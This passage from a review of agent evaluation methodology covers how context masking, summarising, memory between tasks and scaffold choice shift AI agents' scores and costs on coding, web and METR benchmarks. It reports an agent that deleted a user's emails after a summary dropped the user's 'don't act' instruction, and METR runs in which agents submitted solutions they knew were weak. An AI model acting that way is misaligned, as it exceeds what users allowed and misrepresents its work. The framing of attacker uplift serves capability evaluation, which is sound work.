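sₜ = summary(s_prev, Tₖ₊₁, …, Tₜ₋₁₁),

where k is the last turn that the previous summary covered. The agent continues from the shorter context

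(system prompt, task, sₜ, Tₜ₋₁₀, …, Tₜ₋₁).

The first summary covers turns 1 to 21 and leaves turns 22 to 31 intact. The second, 21 turns later, condenses the first summary and turns 22 to 42. A detail from turn 5 stays available only if every summary includes it. The model is prompted to include the user's requirements, finished and pending work, the state of the code, failing tests and changes made so far.

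### Why masking slows growth and summarising stops it

In preliminary runs on 50 tasks, tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. A one-line command to read a source file or run a set of tests can produce thousands of tokens.

Suppose again that each turn adds 2,000 tokens. Tool output makes up 84% of them, or 1,680 tokens, and the reasoning and command make up the other 320. Masking removes a turn's tool output once the turn is more than ten turns old but keeps the reasoning and command, so the context then grows at 16% of the original rate. It holds about 49,000 tokens after 100 turns instead of 200,000, and about 97,000 after 250 turns instead of 500,000.

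Summarising shortens the context at regular intervals. In the same example, the context stays between about 20,000 and 60,000 tokens, plus the length of the summary, however long the run lasts. With masking, the context exceeds the top of that range only at around turn 135, and most runs in the study ended well before then. Masking would shorten the context much less where tool output is short and the model's reasoning is long. Lindenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that software tasks favour masking.

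### What happened to solve rates and costs

The ranges after the solve rates are 95% confidence intervals, and the costs are averages per task.

| Model | Full history | Old output masked | Older turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ± 3.3, $1.12 | 15.0% ± 3.1, $0.55 | 16.0% ± 3.3, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ± 3.7, $0.51 | 24.6% ± 3.8, $0.46 | 24.8% ± 3.9, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ± 4.3, $1.29 | 54.8% ± 4.4, $0.61 | 53.8% ± 4.2, $0.64 |
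| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ± 4.1, $0.41 | 35.6% ± 4.2, $0.18 | 36.0% ± 4.1, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ± 4.3, $0.56 | 36.4% ± 4.2, $0.24 | 31.4% ± 4.0, $0.25 |

"Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it acts. For Gemini, the researchers capped this at 800 tokens to save money.

Costs fell by 41% to 57% in four of the five configurations. The exception was Qwen3-32B with thinking, whose median run lasted 15 turns. The scaffold writes its first summary after 31 turns, so most of these runs ended before it had summarised anything, and this result provides little evidence about the effect of summaries.

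Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that masking old tool output and summarising it both save a lot of money without significantly reducing the solve rate, and that summarising isn't consistently better than masking, which is simpler. That conclusion is reasonable for a company paying for thousands of routine repairs. The appendix is more useful to an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, because it compares the two methods task by task.

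Only two of the ten comparisons with the full history show a significant change in the solve rate, and both are falls for Gemini with thinking. Masking lowered its solve rate by 4.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8) and summarising lowered it by 9.0 (5.2 to 13.0). The fall from masking could easily be chance, because ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The fall from summarising is much harder to dismiss as chance, because none of the 10,000 resamplings used to calculate the interval brought the difference to zero.

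Most of the other changes are small, but the intervals are wide enough that some could be real effects. For example, the interval for masking on Qwen3-32B runs from a loss of five points to a gain of one.

The Gemini rows also show that a context rule can reverse a conclusion about a model. Thinking raised Gemini's score from 32.8% to 40.4% with the full history, but with summaries the score was lower with thinking (31.4%) than without it (36.0%). An evaluator who tested only the summarising scaffold would have concluded that thinking made the model worse at repairing software. Based on average costs, summarising would have saved about $155 over the 500 tasks.

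### Longer runs explain the bills but not the lost tasks

Summarising often made runs longer. Gemini with thinking turned off took 52 turns on average with summaries, 44 with old tool output hidden and 50 with the full history. Qwen3-Coder's runs were 15% longer with summaries than with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop, and encourage it to keep going. Writing the summaries also accounts for up to 7.2% of the total cost.

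This helps to explain why summarising was usually no cheaper than masking. It doesn't explain why Gemini with thinking solved fewer tasks, and the study identifies no cause. More turns could have helped if the agent had used them well. Finding the cause would require reading the runs on tasks that the model solved only with the full history, and checking what was missing from its context when it went wrong.

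To improve the summaries, the researchers asked the summarising model on 150 tasks to also criticise the agent's approach, for example by noting whether it was stuck in a loop. The solve rate didn't improve, and the runs became even longer.

They also found that a setting that works well in one scaffold can work badly in another. In SWE-agent, keeping the last ten outputs worked best in trials with another model, GPT-4.1 mini. In OpenHands, a different open-source scaffold, the same setting sharply reduced the solve rate on a 50-task test. Masking matched summarising again only when the researchers kept the last 58 outputs. They suspect this is because OpenHands leaves failed commands and retries in the history, while SWE-agent removes them, so ten turns in OpenHands contain less useful information.

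The trials that set the window at ten used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the same benchmark used for the comparison, which probably gives hiding and summarising a slight advantage over keeping the full history. Gemini's drops in score are more striking given that advantage, though the settings were tuned on a different model and may have suited Gemini badly.

Combining masking and summarising cost the least. The researchers masked old output throughout and summarised only after a further 43 turns had built up. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone. The solve rate was 2.6 points higher than with the full history, but that is a difference of about one task and could easily be luck.

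### Instructions that disappear from summaries

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined one kind of information that summaries lose: instructions about how to carry out a task, which they call side constraints. Their first experiment followed reports of an agent that had deleted a user's emails. They gave an agent tools to read and delete emails and asked it to suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". After 100,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the history with a summary. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletion.

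In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before the summary, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was gone. Repeating the instruction straight after the summary reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction was a large part of the problem but not all of it.

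The main experiment used 15 instructions of five types. Wang and colleagues inserted each one into 50 long histories from each of three settings: chat, tool use and web research. They then had several methods shorten the histories, and asked a separate model whether the instruction was still there. That model agreed with a human checker on all 50 cases they compared. On average, the methods kept 17% of the instructions. Several things affected the result:

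- **Length.** On tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b kept 36%, even with a prompt that asked for the user's constraints.
- **Position.** Models usually kept instructions better when they came late in the history, close to the request for a summary.
- **Wording.** Adding "This is an important constraint" raised gpt-oss-120b's retention on tool-use histories from 24% to 38%.
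- **Type.** Instructions about process, meaning how the agent should reach an answer, survived least often.

The chat histories are artificial because the researchers built each one by joining about 128 separate conversations. A model could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date by the end. The researchers therefore also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, using single agent runs of about 104,000 tokens. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

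These figures don't carry over directly to the JetBrains experiment. Its summarising rule keeps the task statement word for word, so an instruction in the original issue can't disappear. The methods in the later study could replace everything, including the first message. An evaluator should check which messages a scaffold can replace, particularly if an agent receives some of its instructions partway through a run.

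Wang and colleagues measured whether instructions survived and whether models followed them, not whether agents solved more tasks. Losing an instruction could lower or raise an evaluation score. An agent may fail a task it had worked out because it lost the required answer format. If it loses a restriction on which machines it may attack, it could succeed by attacking a forbidden one.

The researchers also tested a remedy in which a small model reads each user message and copies any lasting instructions into a separate list, which the scaffold attaches to the summary. The list captured 90–95% of the instructions across the three settings. On questions with two possible answers, the share of responses that followed the instruction rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

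Under METR's scheme, losing a user's instruction now looks more like a spurious failure than a trade-off, because this fix is small and general. But the fix wouldn't preserve a password the agent had found in a tool's output, because it reads only what the user wrote.

### Newer models and terminal tasks

Three comparisons from 2026 suggest that the effect of a context rule varies with the model and the type of task. The largest is by Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, who carried out nearly 35,000 runs with three open-weight models. They used 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench 1.0, where an agent works through a command line on jobs such as system administration, data processing and security. These are their solve rates on the software issues, with three attempts at each:

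| Model | Full history | Output cleared at a size limit | Output cleared at every step | Whole history summarised | Output cleared, then history summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 53.0% | 53.7% | 51.3% | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 55.7% | 53.0% | 38.7% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 41.0% | 38.7% | 41.3% | 28.3% | 36.3% |

Clearing output at every step is close to the JetBrains masking rule, but with a window of four outputs instead of ten. Clearing made little difference to two of the models but lowered Devstral's score by 17 points. Summarising lowered Qwen's score by 11 points and GLM's by nearly 13.

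That summarising rule is harsher than the JetBrains one because it leaves no recent turns intact. With a structured summary, keeping some recent turns raised the solve rate by 6.7 to 8.7 points, depending on the model. Clearing old tool output before writing the structured summary helped all three models by a similar amount.

The results for Qwen were worse on Terminal-Bench, where eleven of the twelve rules lowered its success rate by 5 to 13 points. Satish and colleagues suspect that an agent repairing software can recover what it needs by rereading the code, whereas command-line work depends more on earlier outputs and actions. If so, the mild results on SWE-bench Verified are a poor guide to cyber evaluations, where agents also use a command line and may see some information only once.

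But the experiment shortened histories unusually early. In the main software comparison, the limit was between 13,000 and 21,000 tokens, and on Terminal-Bench it was as low as 2,000. Satish and colleagues report that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, doesn't shorten its history until its million-token window is about 97% full. In a smaller test with Qwen, raising the limit from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens increased the solve rate with summaries from 50.7% to 62.7%. An evaluator with room in the context window can probably avoid much of the loss by shortening the history later.

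*Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reran the JetBrains rules on 201 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using open-weight models with thinking switched off. Masking all but the last ten tool outputs changed the solve rate by −0.5 points for one model and +2.0 for another, too little to distinguish from chance. Summarising had no detectable effect on those two models, but lowered the score of a third, Qwen3.8-27B, by 7.8 points. Summarising also saved the most money on that model. Each model attempted each task only once under each rule, so the 7.8-point drop needs confirmation.

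The same study includes a case where shortening the history helped. GLM-4.7-Flash took 171 steps on average, and some of its runs failed because they filled the context window. Masking old output in batches avoided some of these failures and raised its solve rate by 7.8 points on 115 tasks. A full history is therefore better for finding a model's upper limit only if the agent can finish before the context window fills.

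*SWE-Master* (2026) is more favourable to summaries. It tests a rule much like the JetBrains one on SWE-bench Verified with two open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7, and reports greater efficiency with no loss of capability. Runs took more turns, as in the JetBrains study, but *SWE-Master* interprets this as a benefit, because agents could explore further and attempt more corrections before running out of context.

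The main JetBrains finding, that hiding old output usually does little harm to performance on SWE-bench Verified, therefore mostly holds for newer models when the window suits the model and scaffold. The effects of summarising are less predictable. All three comparisons used open-weight models, and Yang and colleagues caution that their results don't show how commercial frontier models, or models with longer reasoning budgets, would behave.

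### When shorter prompts cost more

The cost savings are less certain than the solve rates. If the scaffold edits an early part of the prompt, the provider can no longer reuse its stored copy of the text after the edit, and charges full price for that text. Masking makes such an edit at every turn, because it hides an older output each time a new one arrives.

Yang and colleagues give a rule for when a deletion pays for itself. Removing B tokens saves money if

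R × c × B > (1 − c) × S,

where R is the number of calls still to come, c is the price of a stored token relative to a new one, and S is the number of tokens after the deletion. In their example, the scaffold deletes 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 tokens after them, and stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Each later call saves the equivalent of 100 full-price tokens, but the deletion itself costs 4,500. The agent has to make more than 45 further calls before there is any saving.

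When Yang and colleagues priced stored tokens at a tenth of the normal price, masking raised the cost of a run by 116% for one model and 87% for another. Without the discount, masking lowered the cost by 19% and 25%, respectively. The increases seem to conflict with the JetBrains result for Gemini, where the costs reported by the provider's system fell by more than half. Yang and colleagues calculated their costs from recorded tokens, not from invoices, and used different models, so the two studies don't establish what a given evaluator would pay.

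Agents can also use up the savings by working longer. When Yang and colleagues masked output in batches in SWE-agent, the average run grew from 92 to 116 steps. In another scaffold, agents spent most of the extra steps reading and searching for information again. An evaluator who caps steps could therefore record a failure when an agent needed only a few more to recover the hidden output.

The type of limit can change which context management rule looks better. Masking gives the agent more turns when the limit is on total tokens. But if the limit is on money and cached tokens are heavily discounted, as METR's protocol assumes, a masked agent might get only about half as many turns as one with the full history.

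### Similar totals, different tasks

A model can get almost the same score under two rules while solving different tasks. In Satish and colleagues' experiment, Qwen solved 53 of the 100 software issues in at least two of three attempts with the full history. When the scaffold cleared old output and then summarised, Qwen solved 52. It gained 7 issues that it had missed with the full history and lost 8 that it had solved. It solved 60 issues under at least one of the two rules.

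Some of this difference is chance, since repeating the full-history runs would also solve a few new tasks and fail a few that were solved before. To measure how much a second rule adds, an evaluator could compare the number of tasks solved in six attempts with the full history against the number solved in three attempts under each rule. If the mixture solves more tasks, reporting the score for only one rule would understate what an attacker who can try both could get from the model.

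## Web tasks: clearing context during a search and keeping memory between tasks

A coding agent can usually print a file again after it has been dropped from context. Web agents recover less easily, because it is often unclear which page held the useful part. To answer one hard question, an agent may read 40 long pages, most of them irrelevant. A name on the third page may become useful only when the 35th supplies a date to go with it. If the scaffold has dropped the third page by then, the agent has to find it again with no indication that it matters. But keeping every page fills the context window with text the agent doesn't need.

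Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks, BrowseComp and WebArena. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about obscure facts on the open web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions to have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check, and confirmed that the models of the time couldn't solve them. WebArena has 812 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. In one example from *WebArena* (2023), the agent must look up Pittsburgh's art museums, plan a route between them on a map, and write the route into a project file. The designers host the sites themselves because live websites change and block bots, which makes comparisons over time unfair. According to *WebATLAS* (2025), some of the tasks don't work, and people completed only 78% of the benchmark's tasks.

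Neither benchmark tests anything dangerous, but an attacker's agent would also need to piece together scattered information and find its way around unfamiliar systems.

### Summarise, trim or start again

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compares several ways to continue a search when the context window is nearly full. The model's window holds 128,000 tokens, and roughly a fifth or more of the BrowseComp runs exceeded it. Under each rule, the scaffold steps in at 80% of the window, or about 102,000 tokens:

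- **Summary.** The scaffold replaces the history with a summary, and the agent restarts from there.
- **Discard-75%.** The scaffold deletes the first three quarters of the tool-call history and keeps the rest.
- **Discard-all.** The scaffold deletes the whole tool-call history, and the agent starts again from the question.

If each turn adds 4,000 tokens, the scaffold first clears context after about 25 turns. Discard-75% then makes room for about 19 more turns, and Discard-all for about 25 more.

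DeepSeek's model scored 51.4% without any of these rules, up to 60.2% with summaries, and 67.6% with Discard-all. Runs with summaries averaged 364 steps, which DeepSeek considers inefficient. It reports the Discard-75% results only in a graph. It also tried making several independent attempts at each question and keeping the one with the fewest steps. Discard-all scored about as well with significantly fewer steps. These are all the developer's own results.

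Discard-all works much like giving the agent a second attempt only if it hasn't answered yet. It doesn't require anyone to tell the agent that an earlier answer was wrong, so an attacker without oracle feedback could use it too.

The context rule also changes how DeepSeek's model ranks against its competitors. The report's main table lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 54.9% and doesn't mark that score as using context management. DeepSeek's model is 3.5 points behind GPT-5 without context management and 12.7 points ahead with it.

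Other developers report similar gains for their own models. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports that discard-all raised a medical search agent's score on BrowseComp by 10.6 points, to 57.6%. Its developers observe that an overflowing context often means the agent chose a bad search plan early on and kept following it. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a scaffold that summarises the context when the window is as little as 30% full. It saves the complete history to a file, so the agent can still look up what the summary left out. The developers report accuracy gains of 5–10% on research tasks.

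The gain in percentage points can be smaller on harder questions. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), combining Discard-all with a check of the final answer raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 14 points on BrowseComp, but by only 6.8 points on a harder search benchmark. The starting score on the harder benchmark was only about 10%, so the agent solved about two thirds more questions than before, although *LoHoSearch* treats the improvement as marginal.

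### Giving up with most of the window unused

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models on three search benchmarks, including a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions. Long before the context window was full, agents that kept their full history often gave up or gave a wrong answer that they had called uncertain in their reasoning. The researchers call both outcomes inconclusive search failures. They used a language model to sort the runs into categories, and its labels matched those of human annotators in 98.7% of 300 cases.

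These are the BrowseComp results for two of the models, averaged over five repetitions. The remaining runs ended in confident wrong answers.

| Context rule | Qwen3.5: correct | Inconclusive | No answer | GLM-4.7: correct | Inconclusive | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 33.8% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 49.0% | 1.4% | 41.6% |
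| Old tool outputs cleared at 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 46.0% | 33.6% | 10.2% |
| Outputs kept from last three turns only | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 42.0% | 39.0% | 5.8% |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 44.0% | 3.8% | 42.6% |

On software tasks, context rules mostly saved money and rarely raised the solve rate. Here every rule raised it by at least eight points.

Xia and colleagues suggest that models become more likely to give up as failed searches pile up in the context. Among GLM-4.7 runs of similar length, those with a larger share of unsuccessful steps generally ended inconclusively more often. Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching, up to twice per run, only reduced its rate of inconclusive failures on BrowseComp from 58.2% to 57.8%.

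METR would class giving up this early as a spurious failure, and an evaluator would naturally try to fix it by prompting the model to continue. When that fails, the evaluator might conclude that the model has reached its limit, even though a different context rule would have let it answer many more questions.

The rule that clears old tool outputs removes less than DeepSeek's Discard-all, because it leaves the agent's reasoning in place. The agent could still read its own account of what had gone wrong, which may be why inconclusive failures remained much more common than with summaries.

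The scores with context management may still be too low. Xia and colleagues stopped every run after 100 turns, which probably explains most of the runs without an answer. DeepSeek's runs with summaries averaged more than three times as many steps.

As on software tasks, the best rule varied by model. Sub-agents worked best for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, but GLM-4.7 did better with summaries. Summaries beat clearing for both models on BrowseComp, but clearing did better on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a fixed collection of documents.

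Repeated runs can provide some of the same gain without context management. Xia and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 eight times per question with the full history, discarded the runs in which the model ended unsure or gave up, and took a majority vote among the rest. This scored 62.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 52.7% when every run was counted. At similar numbers of tool calls, the best context rule still did better on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, but repeated runs matched or beat it on the third benchmark, where fewer searches had ended inconclusively.

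### Settings behind published browsing scores

A published browsing score therefore means little without the context rule and the token budget. Anthropic's recipe for reproducing the search scores in its system cards uses the maximum effort setting, a budget of 3 million tokens per task, and compaction. To reproduce another model's score, developers have to look up the effort setting and compaction trigger in that model's card.

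Anthropic also reports separate BrowseComp scores for one agent and for several working together. The corrected scores for Claude Opus 4.6 are 83.7% and 86.6%, respectively. The difference is larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 74.0% and 82.1% in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Extra agents provide separate contexts but can use more tokens in total, so these figures don't isolate the effect of context management. The single-agent figures are also the highest from several configurations.

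According to a secondhand summary by allthings.how, the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that, with a limit of 10 million tokens, Opus 4.7 scored 79.3% on BrowseComp and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%. The Opus 4.6 score matches Anthropic's corrected figure. An outside team that tested either model with a limit of 3 million tokens might well get a lower score for that reason alone.

### Keeping lessons from earlier tasks

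Context rules like these affect a single task, and most evaluations erase everything before the next one. But an attacker could let an agent keep notes between tasks. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that does this and tests it on WebArena.

After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, a model extracts reusable routines, called workflows, from the run. Each workflow describes a goal and lists the steps to reach it, including the page's state, the agent's reasoning and the action at each step. The model replaces specific details with general labels, so "dry cat food" becomes a placeholder for a product name. The scaffold then adds the workflows to the agent's prompt for later tasks on the same website. On a map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name, and later built on that routine to find a place's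 zip code.

With GPT-4, the agent solved 35.5% of WebArena tasks. The best earlier agent without site-specific help from people had solved 23.5%, although it received the pages in a different format.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores general strategies learned from failures as well as successes. Each memory has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. Before a task, the scaffold finds the most similar past tasks by comparing numerical representations of their text, and adds the associated memories to the agent's instructions. Afterwards, a model judges the run and writes new memories. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on shopping tasks, but success rates were similar across simulated judge accuracies between 70% and 90%.

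The team, mostly from Google, compared its method with workflow memory and with no memory on 684 WebArena tasks:

| Model | No memory | Workflow memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

Ouyang and colleagues also found that agents with ReasoningBank took fewer steps on average. Workflow memory helped these newer models much less than it had seemed to help GPT-4.

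### A retest with similar token budgets

Memory uses tokens because a model has to write it and the agent has to read it at every step. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, asked whether agents could do as well by spending those tokens on more steps. They gave the agents with memory up to 10 steps per task. The agent without memory got 15, and a simple program removed duplicated text from the pages it read.

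These are the average success rates over three runs on 655 WebArena tasks, with the tokens used per task:

| Model | No memory, 15 steps | Workflow memory, 10 steps | ReasoningBank, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8%, 73,600 | 39.3%, 99,300 | 39.3%, 82,600 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.7%, 90,200 | 27.0%, 88,500 | 24.6%, 81,000 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.1%, 95,500 | 38.0%, 115,000 | 37.0%, 101,900 |

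The agent without memory scored highest with all three models. It also beat a third method, which turns past actions into small programs that can break when a page updates and its buttons get new identifiers.

The extra steps don't fully explain the results for Gemini 3 Flash. Hajimiri and colleagues also tested an agent with no memory, no page clean-up and only 10 steps. Its success rate, weighted by the number of tasks on each site, was about 41.4%, so neither memory system in the table helped even with the same number of steps. Newer models may already contain most of the knowledge these systems gave older ones. Unhelpful memories can also mislead an agent, which Hajimiri and colleagues suspect happened with GPT-5.4 mini.

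The 10-step limit may have put memory at a disadvantage. The agents in the ReasoningBank experiments must have had a higher limit, because Gemini 2.5 Flash without memory averaged 13.3 steps on the software-project site. But Hajimiri and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they repeated the comparison with higher limits. On a separate benchmark of office software tasks, ReasoningBank and the agent without memory both scored 55.6%.

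Hajimiri and colleagues point out that most tasks in both benchmarks are self-contained. Memory could matter much more if later tasks depended on facts from earlier ones. For example, an agent that spends weeks inside one company's network could reuse passwords, machine names and knowledge of which defences are active.

### When wiping understates and keeping leaks

If an evaluator wipes an agent's memory before every task, the score measures how well the agent does without experience from earlier tasks. An attacker's agent that has already broken into 50 similar systems might do better, and the evaluation would not measure that improvement.

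Keeping the memory causes a different problem if the test tasks resemble one another. Many WebArena tasks share a template and differ only in the details filled in. For example, one task might be to find the total of a customer's latest cancelled order, and another to find the same total for a different customer. An agent that solves the first can store the route to the answer. If it also stores facts from the page, it may already have the answer to a later question. A real attacker wouldn't normally get to practise on a series of near-identical targets in the same order.

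To test whether workflow memory only helps agents repeat the same template, Wang and colleagues picked one task from each template, which left 197 tasks. Memory still raised the success rate from 20.5% to 33.2%, so it did more than help with repetition. The gain may have been larger on the full benchmark, at about 17 points compared with 12.7. That estimate assumes the matching agent without memory scored about 19%, as its results on the five sites imply, rather than the 15.0% total the study reports. Repeated templates could explain the difference, but the smaller set also gave the agent fewer tasks to learn from.

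A memory that grows during the test also makes the score harder to interpret. The agent attempts the first tasks with almost no memory and the last with a great deal, so the average doesn't show how well either a new agent or an experienced one performs. The score also depends on the order of the tasks. If a website crashes during one task, the agent may miss a lesson it would have used on later tasks, and rerunning only the failed task at the end doesn't undo the effect on the others.

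### Building memory first and then freezing it

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by building the memory on development tasks and freezing it before the test. All tasks from one template should go into either the development set or the test set, or the memory may already contain the solution to a test task. If the claim is about unfamiliar targets, no website or network should appear in both sets.

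The agent first works through the development tasks, updating its memory along the way. The evaluator then saves the memory and makes it read-only. Both systems described here store readable text, so someone can search it for answers to the test tasks. Every test task starts from the same saved memory and a fresh copy of the website, so the order of the test tasks doesn't matter and the evaluator can rerun a crashed task without repeating the others. Building the memory several times is worthwhile because the order of the development tasks affects what the agent learns.

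The original workflow study also compared a frozen memory with learning during the test on Mind2Web, another web benchmark, which has separate training tasks. With GPT-4, an earlier method without workflows chose the correct next step 36.2% of the time, compared with 45.1% for an agent with a frozen memory from the training tasks and 43.6% for one that learned during the test. On unfamiliar kinds of website, the earlier method scored 18.6%, the agent with the frozen memory 32.6%, and the one that learned during the test 35.5%. Freezing the memory therefore kept most of the benefit, although the earlier method differed in more than its lack of memory.

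For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the useful comparison has four conditions. The scores here are invented:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 30% |
| No memory, with the tokens spent on extra steps | 35% |
| Frozen memory | 42% |
| Memory that keeps growing during the test | 50% |

Frozen memory adds 12 points, but an attacker could get 5 of them by letting the agent run longer. The 8-point gap between the last two conditions could come from real learning or from similarities between test tasks. If the gap shrinks to 2 points when the evaluator repeats those conditions with one test task per template, most of it probably came from the similarities.

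Which score to use depends on the threat. A score measured with frozen memory fits a criminal group that has practised on similar systems and then attacks a new one. For an intruder who stays in one network, knowledge of that network is part of the capability, so the evaluator should let the memory grow within a long task or a realistic series of tasks. The resources needed to build the memory also matter less to a group that can reuse it against hundreds of targets.

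Setting aside some tasks for development leaves fewer for the test. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* splits 120 BrowseComp questions evenly between development and validation. With 60 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±13 percentage points. Running every condition on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but an evaluator would probably still need several hundred tasks to detect a memory effect of 5 percentage points.

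## The same model in different scaffolds: METR, GAIA and ARC-AGI-3

The experiments on context rules and memory mostly changed one part of a scaffold at a time. An evaluator also has to choose a whole scaffold, including its loop, tools and prompts, and a different one might have given a higher score. Three comparisons from 2026 each ran the same models in different scaffolds. The differences in score ranged from undetectable on METR's technical tasks to about 80 percentage points on a set of puzzle games, for one model at one of its settings.

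### METR's scaffolds and the commercial coding products

METR measures most of its time horizons with two scaffolds of its own. Some people doubt the results because Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their coding products, Claude Code and Codex, which might get much more out of the same model. METR published a test of that idea in February 2026.

METR uses two scaffolds, the simple ReAct loop and Triframe. Before every action, Triframe separately calls the model as an adviser to suggest a strategy. Several more calls then propose actions in parallel, several raters compare the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the action with the highest rating. If an agent has to repair a program, for example, one call might propose running all the tests and another might propose rewriting a file straight away. The raters could reject the rewrite before it does any damage.

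Codex is closer to ReAct, with a single loop but a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the agent can start sub-agents to search the code or plan its next steps. Both products have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also optimised these products for their own models, while METR hasn't optimised its scaffolds for any model family.

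METR had already measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, making only minor changes to the products, such as adding messages that showed the agent how much of its token budget it had used.

### What the bootstrap samples show

Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5% of samples.

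A bootstrap sample is a simulated repeat of an experiment. The analyst draws results at random from those already collected, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new set is as large as the original. Some tasks appear two or three times and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates both scaffolds' scores. Over thousands of samples, the share in which each scaffold scores higher shows how much the ranking depends on which tasks happened to be in the test.

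Suppose two scaffolds get the same result on 88 of 100 tasks, scaffold A alone solves another 7, and scaffold B alone solves the remaining 5. A leads by two tasks, but it would come out ahead in only about two thirds of bootstrap samples. For that lead to be significant at the usual 5% level, A would have to come out ahead in about 97.5% of them.

By that standard, the Opus 4.5 result favours neither scaffold. The GPT-5 result favours Triframe, but chance alone would produce a lead at least that large, in either direction, almost 30% of the time. These shares don't show how large the differences were. A share near 50% can mean that two scaffolds are equally good or that the test was too imprecise to detect a moderate gain.

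### Checks on the comparison

METR checked whether its test might have put the products at a disadvantage. The budget per attempt had been 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5 in every scaffold. A plot of score against tokens suggested that Opus 4.5 might still have been improving in Claude Code when its budget ran out. METR therefore repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

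It also read transcripts from tasks on which a product had done much worse than METR's own scaffold. Some of these failures came from scoring code that rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs. Others came from the agents' behaviour:

- GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report to a user who didn't exist, offering to do further work if the user wanted it.
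- In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan and realised only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution anyway.
- In a task that limited how often the agent could query a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wasted most of its queries in several runs, because its script didn't print the results.

METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt that discourages giving up early, could make the products perform moderately better. Under its 2024 procedure, some habits like giving up early would count as spurious failures. So the comparison probably slightly understates what the products can do.

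In early measurements, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 seemed to do better in Triframe. Each product was therefore compared with the METR scaffold that appeared to suit its model. Because this was a demanding comparison, the result shows that METR didn't lose much by using its own scaffolds for these two models, but not that scaffolds make no difference. METR had also seen no major gains from the products in earlier trials with other models. It didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may work better in Codex, but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.

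### Three scaffolds on GAIA

The differences were much larger in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026). The study tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and used 53 questions from the easiest of GAIA's three levels and 86 from the middle one. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

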